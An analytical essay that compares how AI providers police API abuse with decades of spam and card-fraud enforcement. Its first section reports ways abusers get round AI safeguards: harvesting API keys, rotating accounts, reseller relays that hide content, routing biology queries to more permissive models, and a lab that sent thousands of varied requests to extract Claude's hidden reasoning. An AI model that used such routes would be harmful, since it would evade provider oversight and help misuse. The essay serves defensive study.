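# What Decades of Spam and Fraud Enforcement Predict About Policing AI API Abuse

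## What is AI API abuse, and how do providers police it?

AI API abuse is the use of a commercial AI model through its API by people who have not paid, whom the developer has barred, or who want the model for something the developer forbids. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the model over the internet and receive answers, with no chat window and often no human present. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models this way. To keep abusers out, they monitor accounts, limit how fast each one can send requests, check identities and ban offenders. Email providers, banks and social networks have used much the same tools for decades against opponents who kept adapting, and they have left a record of what the tools achieved and where the abuse went next.

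### How API access works

For example, a programmer who wants to build on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, opens an account and creates an API key, which is a long secret string of characters. Anthropic's *API overview* explains that the programmer's software sends the key with every request, and that each response includes one identifier for the request and another for the organisation that owns the key. Because the provider's servers check only the key, anyone who has it can use the account.

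Most customers pay in advance by buying credits. Each successful request draws down the balance, and customers can set the account to buy more credits when it runs low, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* Some organisations get a monthly bill instead, and some subscription plans include free API credits. Free credits reward people who open many accounts, while automatic top-ups and monthly billing let a thief run up charges before the account owner notices.

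The provider also keeps a log. By default, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, answers and the results of its automatic checks. Customers with OpenAI's approval can have their content left out, which is called zero data retention. Even a full log may not show who is sending the requests. One API customer may run an app with thousands of users, and Anthropic lets the customer decide whether to pass along an identifier for each of them. Without identifiers, the provider may see all those users as one busy account. One operator may also be behind thousands of accounts without the provider knowing.

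### Four kinds of abuse

The four kinds of AI API abuse are theft of access, resale, illicit distillation and use of the model for harm. They differ in who gets hurt and in how many requests the abuser needs. The number of requests matters because many of the provider's tools detect abuse by request volume.

Theft of access means using a model without paying for it. The mildest version is collecting free allowances repeatedly. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to 64 AI services into unofficial APIs, 93% of them created in 2026. On about a fifth of the routes the study traced, the software could choose or rotate among several accounts, so it could switch when one account's allowance ran out. The study covered free web and app access, not developer APIs, but the same trick works wherever a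 new account comes with free credit.

Other thieves pay with stolen cards or use somebody else's key. Customers leave keys in public code, phone apps and web pages, and criminals search for them there. One operator described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets. Malware also copies AI keys and session tokens (the small files that keep a user logged in) from infected computers. Okta, a company that sells login security, found criminals selling these keys and tokens in forums and messaging channels.

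Free-credit fraud uses up the provider's computing time. A stolen card hurts the cardholder, and then the provider when the bank reverses the charge. The owner of a stolen key gets the bill, which can reach nearly $1 million according to *AI Token Jacking*, a blog post by the security vendor Gridinsoft that relays findings from the research group Unit 42. The owner may also get the blame, since the thief's activity appears under the owner's name. Thieves gain more the more they use, so theft tends to produce heavy traffic, though Anthropic describes one attacker who used a single victim's key to run further intrusions for roughly three weeks.

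A reseller proxy, also known as a transfer station, sells access to a model by passing its customers' requests through accounts it controls. The customers are often people the provider does not serve. Anthropic prohibits sales in unsupported regions, and OpenAI's API is not directly accessible from China, Russia or Iran. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat using these services as misconduct in itself, given the prices and the regional bans, and that seems fair.

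The provider loses control over who uses its model, and buyers often lose out too. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a check designed to identify the underlying model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. A reseller has to carry all its customers' traffic, which can be heavy even if any one customer sends very little, and the provider sees only the combined traffic.

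Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes illicit when a lab does it covertly and against the provider's terms. Illicit distillation directly harms the company that paid to develop the original model. Anthropic argues that it also harms the public, because the original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. It requires a large number of exchanges with the original model. The 2026 campaigns for which Anthropic gives a count ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million. The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and the labs it accuses are its competitors.

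Use for harm covers intrusion into computer systems, scams and weapons research. Its victims usually have no dealings with the provider. The volume of use varies widely. An app studio in China ran a network of dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users whom the studio had told they were talking to humans. In a much smaller case, someone used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The proposal was about weakening a virus, and Anthropic's automatic checks let it through, but the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to strengthen one.

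These kinds of abuse support one another. Thieves supply resellers with keys, and some resellers record their customers' conversations and sell them to labs for distillation. The grant writer was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers of a single reseller. That reseller's operators logged in through connections shared with an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. A provider investigating one suspicious account may therefore be dealing with a card thief, a shopkeeper and a virologist at the same time.

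### The enforcement cycle

Policing begins at sign-up. "Know your customer" (KYC) is the banking term for rules or practices that require a business to establish who its customers are before or while serving them. TechRadar reported that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the requirements as a physical government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and, for organisations, a legal name, address and registration number. Most of these checks happen after sign-up. Anthropic may ask when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during a routine check, or when an account shows signs of resale or of operating from an unsupported country.

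After signing up, a customer faces a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or how much text an account may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* also sets monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. New organisations may start with a cap below $500 until they have built up a history, partly to deter fraud. The spending cap is probably more restrictive than the rate limit. The dating-app messages averaged about 117 a minute, far below the 4,000 a minute that the lowest standard tier now allows for Claude Opus 5.5. However, each account has its own caps, so the studio could multiply its allowance by using its many throwaway organisations.

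Classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or accounts into categories such as abusive and acceptable, check requests as they arrive. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models instructed or trained to spot particular violations. When a classifier flags a request, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Some abuse can't be detected from single requests. Each dating-app exchange looked like ordinary role play and revealed neither the deception nor the money. Anthropic therefore also summarises interactions and analyses the summaries together to find patterns that show only in aggregate, a method it applies to possible hacking, among other things. This is a form of account-level monitoring, which means judging an account by its whole pattern of use, payment and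 connection, as well as by single requests.

People handle the cases that automatic rules can't settle. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, describes thresholds that trigger automatic action and human reviewers who audit the system and decide edge cases. The most serious cases go to specialists. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they detect suspicious activity, investigate what the actor was doing, attribute it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, use what they learned to strengthen the safeguards, and share the findings with governments and partners. They detect activity through outside tips and public sources as well as Anthropic's own tools.

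A case from May 2026 went through the whole cycle. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways related to how easily it spreads and escapes immunity. The application pointed to civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, which prompted an investigation. The investigation led to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not sell. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI labs and government authorities.

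The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and it had changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Criminologists call this displacement, which means that abuse moves to another method, target or provider after somebody closes one route.

Most bans involve no such investigation. Anthropic says the usual grounds are repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-up from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and the page's July update lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Both figures cover all of Anthropic's products, including the consumer apps. They count accounts, not people, so an operator who loses 5,000 fake accounts adds 5,000 to the total.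 The near-eightfold rise could reflect better detection, more abuse, or the same abusers coming back more often.

How much a ban achieves depends on how hard it is for the banned user to open another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) builds this into a plan for a hypothetical AI developer. The developer uses identity checks to make opening another account harder, has a team of testers look for ways around those checks, and uses the results to estimate how much time an abuser loses with each ban.

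### Why spam and fraud are the natural comparison

An email address, a card number, a social media profile and an API account each stand in for a person, and each is much easier to obtain than a real person. The same criminals sometimes deal in several of them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that ran an automated system for opening accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, getting them through identity checks and storing them for later. The group also attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, after stealing API keys from one AI vendor. The comparison between API abuse and spam or card fraud is weakest where an hour with the model is enough to do harm, because spammers and card thieves depend on volume.

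Opponents in all these fields also learn from each block. A spammer can send test messages to his own mailbox and see which ones arrive. Similarly, one lab that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

Strict rules also affect honest users. Spam filters block legitimate email, and banks decline legitimate purchases. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000 of them, about one in ten. This rate doesn't show how often it bans the wrong person, because most banned users never appeal and guilty users can appeal too. Rules can also affect people who have done nothing to attract attention. TechRadar found users uneasy about what would happen to their passport data. Scientists face a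 particular problem because someone asking about a toxin may be designing a painkiller. After several such cases, Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in such highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities is to limit them to users it has vetted.

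## How was email spam brought under control, and what did spammers do next?

Email providers brought spam under control by keeping it out of people's inboxes, but they never stopped spammers from sending it. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam. Yet Gmail keeps more than 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing (mail that tricks people into giving up passwords or money) out of its users' inboxes and blocks nearly 15 billion messages a day, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. If that percentage is right, no more than about 15 million bad messages a day get through. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so that would be about one message per user every five or six months. The real number is probably higher, because Google can count only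 the spam it recognises.

### Blocklists and botnets

A blocklist is a shared register of internet addresses that have recently sent spam. The people who run one set up spamtraps, which are email addresses that belong to nobody, and list the internet address of any computer that sends mail to them. When a computer tries to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up that computer's address and refuses the message if the address is on the list. This takes little computing power because the server doesn't have to read the message.

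Blocklists work well against a spammer who owns a few servers. Spammers responded by using botnets, networks of ordinary people's computers that criminals control through malware. Each newly infected computer has an address that isn't on a blocklist yet, and its owner usually doesn't know it is sending spam.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how many machines in a large botnet called Storm appeared on a blocklist. In the spring of 2008, the researchers checked Storm's machines against the Composite Blocking List, which held 4 to 6 million addresses at any one time. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and the rest were added within a median of an hour and a half.

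Storm kept sending despite that speed. One campaign for an online pharmacy divided 348 million messages among 31,348 computers, or about 11,000 each, so losing any one of them hardly mattered. Many mail servers also didn't use a blocklist. Kanich and colleagues found many small domains that seemed to have no effective defence, and a listed computer could still deliver spam to them.

### Content filters and altered messages

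A content filter examines the message itself. Early filters used hand-written rules, such as a ban on certain words. Statistical filters replaced those rules with counts of how often each word occurs in mail that users have reported as spam and in mail they have kept.

Suppose "pharmacy" appears in 4% of spam messages and 0.1% of legitimate ones. Finding the word in a new message then multiplies the odds that it is spam by 40. If the odds were even before, they are now 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The filter repeats this for the other words, including those that are more common in legitimate mail and so lower the odds. The simplest version multiplies all the results together, as if the words occurred independently. If the final odds pass a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder.

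The "report spam" button keeps the examples that filters learn from up to date. *Spam and Online Fraud*, a textbook chapter, describes spam as the first kind of abuse that users could report and the first that engineers fought with machine learning. At a large provider, the first people to report a spam campaign protect everyone who would have received it later. AI companies have no comparable group of people to report abuse, because the person who receives the answer to an abusive API request is usually the person who sent the request.

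Spammers responded by making every message different. Storm's operators sent each infected computer a template, a list of addresses and several "dictionaries" of interchangeable parts. The computer used these to assemble a unique message for each recipient. Other spammers put their text inside a picture, where a filter that counts words can't read it. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported a return of image spam in March 2010, when the size of individual spam messages jumped by 30%. Spammers also sent more messages. If a filter stops 99 messages out of 100, a spammer can reach as many people as before by sending 100 times as many, as long as sending costs almost nothing.

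Even so, by 2008 filters at the big providers were keeping most spam out of inboxes. Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department, set slightly looser than the default, let through about one in 760. The researchers warn against ranking the services based on one short campaign.

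Hotmail refused most of the Storm botnet's mail, while Gmail accepted much of it and then put it in the junk folder. Spammers learn less from Gmail's approach, because the infected computer reports a successful delivery whether or not anyone will ever see the message.

### Why one sale in 12 million could pay

The main purpose of *Spamalytics* was to find out how many people buy things from spam. Storm, the botnet it studied, had three layers. The operators' master servers issued orders, worker machines sent the mail, and proxies passed messages between the two. An infected computer automatically became a proxy if outside machines could reach it. The researchers therefore infected eight of their own machines, waited for workers to connect, and altered the orders as they passed through.

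The researchers replaced the links in some of the spam with links to a copy of the pharmacy's website. Visitors could fill a shopping basket but got an error message at checkout, so nobody paid or handed over card details. The researchers also intercepted fake electronic postcards, which Storm used to infect new computers, and replaced the malware with a harmless program. They argued that the experiment did no new harm, because Storm would have sent the same mail through other proxies and people who clicked were safer on the researchers' sites than on the originals.

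| Stage | Pharmacy spam | Fake postcards |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

In 26 days, the pharmacy campaign produced 28 orders totaling $2,731.88, or one order for every 12.4 million addresses. All but one were for male-enhancement products. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's activity. On that basis, the whole campaign took in roughly $7,000 a day and would have made about $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending. The spammer probably kept about half and the pharmacy the rest. Kanich and colleagues admit that extrapolating from such a small sample is dangerous.

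The campaign would have lost money for anyone who had to hire a botnet. At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, sending it would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what it brought in. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for their own profit, because it went to almost the same mix of email domains as the fake postcards, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to send. Another million messages cost the owners almost nothing, and their main expense was the labour of perhaps two or three good programmers. The postcards also added an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 computers to the botnet each day, which largely offset the effect of blocklists.

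Advertisers who use paper mail can't work like this, because a conventional mailing cost at least $250 per thousand letters at the time, over 3,000 times the price of hired spam, and needed a response from about one recipient in fifty. The spammers' margin was also thin, which encouraged Kanich and colleagues because a modest new cost might make such campaigns unprofitable. Similar reasoning motivated proposals to make senders spend computing time on each message, and research on the few banks that processed spammers' sales.

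Spam cost everyone else far more than it earned the spammers. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, used infiltration studies of this kind to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion. That is about $100 of damage for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio must be higher because the cost figure covers only the United States. Spammers' income is therefore a poor guide to how much is worth spending to stop them.

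### Going after the senders

The United States tried legislation first. The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, permits unsolicited commercial email but requires honest headers and subject lines, a postal address and a working way to opt out. Companies with a reputation to protect had good reason to comply, but botnet operators were already breaking more serious laws and had no reason to follow this one. Spam volume still set a new record every year through 2008, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). The Act didn't bring spam volume down, though volume might have grown faster without it.

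A much more dramatic attempt came on 11 November 2008, when the two firms that connected McColo to the internet withdrew their services. McColo was a Californian server rental company whose customers included the controllers of several major botnets. Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing, but the two firms acted after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, so the infected computers kept running but could no longer receive instructions.

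Spam fell at once, though estimates of the drop differ. IronPort, a mail-security firm, first estimated a 41% drop from October's average of 190 billion messages a day (Computerworld, *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*). Google (2009) saw a 70% drop across the business mail it filtered.

Spam volume began to recover within two weeks of the McColo shutdown, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). By January it had risen 156% since the shutdown, by Google's measure. After a 70% drop, that would put it at about three-quarters of the old level. By the second half of March it had fully recovered. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction, but that total volume recovered anyway. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets and limiting how much each one sent to avoid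 drawing attention to their new hosts.

Much of the mail that vanished was mail that providers could already block easily. Clayton examined the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some of them, the provider rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist, and these rejections fell from up to 900,000 a day before the shutdown to about 50,000 after it. Rejections by blocklist also fell by more than spam as a whole, so the remaining spam was harder for blocklists to catch. A customer who relied on blocklists alone would have noticed a smaller drop in spam than the overall one.

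Later shutdowns achieved less. When the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, spam returned to its old level in under a month. When another host, Real Host, was shut down, spam recovered in two days. Investigators then attacked the botnets directly and crippled several, including Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers. Spam in the first quarter of 2010 was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but 6% higher than a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

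I would still count McColo as a success, since it bought four months of relief for the price of two cancelled contracts.

### Sender authentication

Botnets had made the sending computer's address disposable. The sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, is a more durable thing to judge because a company keeps its domain for years and builds up a history. But anyone could put any domain there. As *Spam and Online Fraud* explains, email's basic protocol dates from 1982 and has almost no security, and the sender fills in the "From" line.

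Engineers added three standards to make sender addresses harder to forge. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain has published. A message can pass either check and still show the reader a different domain in the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) therefore requires the domain that passed to match the one the reader sees. It also lets the owner tell receivers whether to quarantine a message that fails, reject it or take no action.

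Adoption was slow where it was voluntary and faster where it was required. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) scanned 12 million domains and found SPF on 56.5% of them. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards, and the share using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

These standards make it harder to forge somebody else's domain, but a spammer can still register a new one, publish the correct records and pass every check. The owner of a lookalike such as qoogle.com can authenticate it just as well as Google can authenticate google.com. Scammers similarly obtained genuine security certificates for newly created fraudulent domains, which made their websites look legitimate (Bisson, 2018).

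A spammer can also take over an existing account with a password stolen through phishing or a data breach. The mail then comes from a real domain with a good history and passes authentication, which makes it more convincing. AI providers face the same problem with stolen API keys.

### The bulk-sender rules

For years, a provider that rejected all unauthenticated mail would also have rejected a lot of legitimate mail. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for everything sent to Gmail. According to Google, the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%.

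Google and Yahoo then introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies them to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending messages people don't want, and make it easy to unsubscribe. Yahoo defines bulk senders more broadly. Mailgun, an email delivery company, quotes Marcel Becker of Yahoo as saying that any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself one. This seems wise, because spammers can stay just below a published threshold on each domain they use.

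Microsoft followed in May 2025 with similar authentication rules for high-volume senders to its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. Google stepped up its enforcement in November 2025, issuing temporary and permanent rejections for mail that doesn't comply.

The published results come mostly from Google. Valimail, which sells authentication services, repeats them in its post *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. The drop of 265 billion is modest, since Gmail blocks that many messages in about eighteen days. More importantly, these figures measure compliance. The count of unauthenticated mail falls when an honest company fixes its settings, but also when a spammer authenticates his own domain.

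User reports measure the outcome more directly. In the first month of the 2024 holiday season, Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier. Google credits security features it had launched over the previous year, so the bulk-sender rules can account for only part of the drop, and it isn't clear how much.

The rules also create work for honest senders. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders were unfamiliar with the requirements, though large senders, who bear most of the burden, were more likely to know about them.

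Spam's share of all email has fallen slowly. Kaspersky put it at 56% in 2017, as Bisson reports, and at just under 45% in 2025. Some of that decline may reflect growth in legitimate mail. Spam can also be more dangerous than advertising. Kaspersky counted over 144 million encounters with malicious or potentially unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before. A great deal of spam now appears outside email. Facebook removed 730 million pieces of it in three months of 2024, according to *Spam and Online Fraud*.

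## What did card and payment fraud controls stop, and where did the fraud go?

Banks have nearly eliminated some kinds of payment fraud and made others less profitable, but criminals have moved to whatever the new controls didn't cover. When chips made cards hard to copy, thieves relied on stolen card numbers. When banks began asking online shoppers to prove who they were, criminals talked customers into giving up the proof or sending the money themselves. Britain publishes unusually detailed fraud figures. Criminals there took £1.28 billion in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking trade association. Banks stopped another £1.68 billion of payments that account holders hadn't authorised, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take that way.

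### How a bank scores a card payment

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a system based on one their industrial partner used every day. The first layer takes a few milliseconds to check the PIN if there is one, whether the card is active, whether the account has enough money, and how many attempts someone has made. The cap on attempts works like an API rate limit and stops a thief from guessing until a guess succeeds.

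Blocking rules come next. They are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. For example, a bank might refuse any online payment to an unsecured website. These rules ignore the customer's history. They must be right almost every time, because each mistake turns away an honest customer.

Once a payment has passed both layers and gone through, the system compares it with the cardholder's spending profile. The profile includes the customer's average spending, the usual number of purchases per day and the location of the last one. Scoring rules, also written by hand, pick out patterns that investigators already know. For example, a payment made within an hour of one on another continent might score 0.95 out of 1. A statistical model combines about fifty details to estimate the probability of fraud, and can find patterns that no investigator has noticed. Investigators phone the owners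 of the riskiest cards and block any card that a thief has used.

Banks can also score a payment before approving it, and for online payments they may consider whether the customer has used the same phone or computer before. Besides approving or declining the payment, they can then challenge the customer for more proof, such as a one-time passcode. A challenge takes an honest customer a few seconds and stops a thief who has only the card number. Anthropic's identity checks on suspicious accounts work in a similar way.

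### Late labels and changing fraud

The model learns from past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Investigators supply some labels within a day, but only for cards the system has already flagged. Most other fraud labels come from cardholders who dispute a payment they don't recognise, which can lead the bank to reverse it (a chargeback). These labels are fairly reliable because cardholders know whether a purchase was theirs, although some dispute purchases they made.

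Disputes are slow, however, because people often don't check their statements right away and the paperwork takes more time. If nobody has disputed a payment after a set period, such as a month, the system counts it as genuine. A fraud that the cardholder never notices therefore trains the model to accept similar payments.

Customers and criminals both change their habits, which engineers call drift. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured its effect using data on about 76 million online payments by European cardholders, of which roughly 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day and counted how many of those cards had been used for fraud.

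In one test on 2014–2015 data, most labels arrived 15 days late. A model that was never retrained found an average of 23 fraudulent cards a day, and daily retraining on the late labels raised that only to 24. Combining the retrained model with a second one that learned only from the investigators' recent findings raised it to 38.

Fresh labels explain only part of that gain, because the investigators' findings also concentrate on the riskiest cards. Another comparison better isolates the effect of delay. A model with complete labels for the past week, which no real bank could have, found 30 fraudulent cards a day. A similar model whose labels were a week older found 25, about a sixth fewer.

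AI companies get labels like these mainly for theft of access, through chargebacks on stolen cards and probably complaints from the owners of stolen API keys. Resale, illicit distillation and harmful use produce neither disputes nor an equivalent of spam reports. Labels for those come mainly from outside tips and the companies' own investigators, who mostly see accounts that existing checks have flagged.

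### Chip cards

A card's magnetic stripe carries the same data at every purchase. Criminals hid readers in cash machines, copied the stripes and made duplicate cards. A chip generates a new code for each payment, using a secret that is very hard to extract, so a recording of one payment can't be used to make another.

UK Finance says counterfeit card fraud has fallen since 2008, and credits the introduction of chips in Britain and their later spread abroad. The spread abroad mattered because thieves used copies of British cards in countries where machines still accepted the magnetic stripe. Counterfeit fraud on British cards cost £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025, a drop of 87%.

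Chips didn't stop thieves from typing stolen card numbers into websites. Cases of this "card not present" fraud, which also covers phone and mail orders, rose from 1.44 million in 2016 to 3.20 million in 2025. But losses peaked at £506 million in 2018 and were £424 million in 2025, slightly less than in 2016. The average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, so thieves now have to use more than twice as many cards to steal the same amount.

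Displacement from counterfeiting can explain only a little of this growth, because counterfeiting was already small by 2016 and people have started buying far more online. Some thieves went back to older methods, and losses from lost and stolen cards rose from £96 million to £110 million.

### Strong customer authentication

European law requires banks to verify many electronic payments through strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. For online payments, the code must also be specific to the amount and the recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to buy something else. Some payments are exempt, including many contactless ones, and the requirement may not apply when the seller is outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

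The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it. Card fraud as a share of spending was about 17 times higher when the seller was outside the European Economic Area than when the payment was domestic.

This is good evidence that authentication works, but sellers outside the EEA may be riskier for other reasons. Authenticated bank transfers had higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks authenticate the largest and riskiest transfers. The figures also begin in 2022, after the requirement took effect, so they don't show earlier levels of card fraud. They show no clear fall in the card fraud rate between 2022 and 2024.

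Fraudsters concentrate on the payments that are easiest to attack. Remote payments made up about 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of card fraud. The two authorities suggest that fraudsters look for small payments that are exempt from authentication and test large numbers of card details on sites outside the EEA.

UK Finance describes criminals who get past authentication by tricking people into reading out a one-time passcode, then use it to make a purchase or add the victim's card to a digital wallet. UK Finance still credits passcodes with reducing the average loss per case.

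### Persuading customers to send the money

A criminal who persuades the account holder to make the payment doesn't need to steal a card or a password. The British industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The real customer logs in from their usual phone and passes every identity check, so a system designed to detect impostors doesn't catch the fraud.

In the EEA, fraudulent bank transfers rose by 24% in 2024 to €2.5 billion. Fraud in which a criminal had manipulated the payer grew from 65% to 74% of the total, or from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion. That increase is larger than the whole rise in transfer fraud, so other transfer fraud fell slightly. The European Central Bank's press release *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop.

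British banks have had some success against one version of the scam, in which the victim means to pay a solicitor or a tax office but sends the money to a criminal. Banks now check whether the name the customer enters matches the name on the receiving account and show warnings before the payment goes through. This version made up over half of authorised losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025.

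Scams in which the victim intends to pay the recipient but is deceived about what the money is for, such as a car that doesn't exist or a fake fund, have grown instead. Checking the recipient's name doesn't help because it matches the account, and people who trust the seller tend to ignore warnings. Investment scams alone took £221.5 million in 2025, 40% more than the year before. They often begin with small payments that look normal. Romance scams follow a similar pattern, and their victims make almost ten payments on average.

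### Did total losses fall?

| UK losses | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £8.7m | £4.7m |
| Card not present | £432.3m | £452.6m | £423.5m |
| All card fraud | £618.1m | £574.2m | £594.9m |
| All unauthorised fraud | £768.8m | £783.8m | £703.4m |
| Authorised scams | no comparable figure | £420.7m | £576.4m |
| Total | no comparable figure | £1,204.6m | £1,279.8m |

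Card fraud losses in Britain were about 4% lower in 2025 than in 2016, even though people were spending much more by card. UK Finance's ratio of fraud to card turnover fell by about a third, from 0.084 to 0.057. The report doesn't state the unit, but percentages fit the size of British card spending. If so, fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p for every £100 spent.

The total looks worse once it includes authorised scams. Between 2020 and 2025, unauthorised losses fell by £80 million and authorised losses rose by £156 million. Total losses rose by 6%, well below inflation, so they fell in real terms. Cases rose by a third, to 4.06 million. In the EEA, fraud rose by 17% in 2024 but stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments.

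These figures can't show whether the same criminals moved from one kind of fraud to another. Running a fake investment fund takes different skills from using stolen card numbers, and scams may have grown anyway as people spent more time online. Still, the controls seem to have done more than move fraud around, because total losses did not keep up with spending, as they would have if scams had replaced all the card fraud that banks prevented.

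### Making someone else pay

A business has more reason to prevent fraud when it bears the loss. In the United States, the bank that issued a card used to absorb most of the loss when a thief paid with a counterfeit copy in a shop, so shops had little reason to buy chip terminals. In October 2015 the card networks moved the loss to whichever side hadn't upgraded to chips. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the shop paid.

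The change encouraged shops to upgrade without a law requiring it. American fraud also shifted towards online purchases. The change probably contributed to the later fall in counterfeit fraud on British cards, because thieves had fewer places to use the counterfeits. The British figures don't show how much of that fall came from this change and how much came from upgrades in other countries.

In the EEA, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. In October 2024, Britain began requiring payment firms to refund most victims of authorised scams, normally within five business days, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Many large banks already gave refunds voluntarily, but receiving firms had generally paid nothing, even when the scammer was their customer. Seers reported for Reuters that no other country requires such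 refunds.

The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after objections from parts of the banking industry, as the consumer group Which? recounts in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. More than 99% of eligible claims fall below the lower limit. The rule doesn't cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and firms can refuse to refund customers who were especially careless.

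The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to review the rule's first year. It found that scam losses through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, were about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million transferred. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

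The firms with the worst records improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced it by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%. We would expect this pattern if liability changed their behaviour, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve the next year anyway. Frontier Economics also had no unaffected firms to compare them with, because the rule applied to everyone at once.

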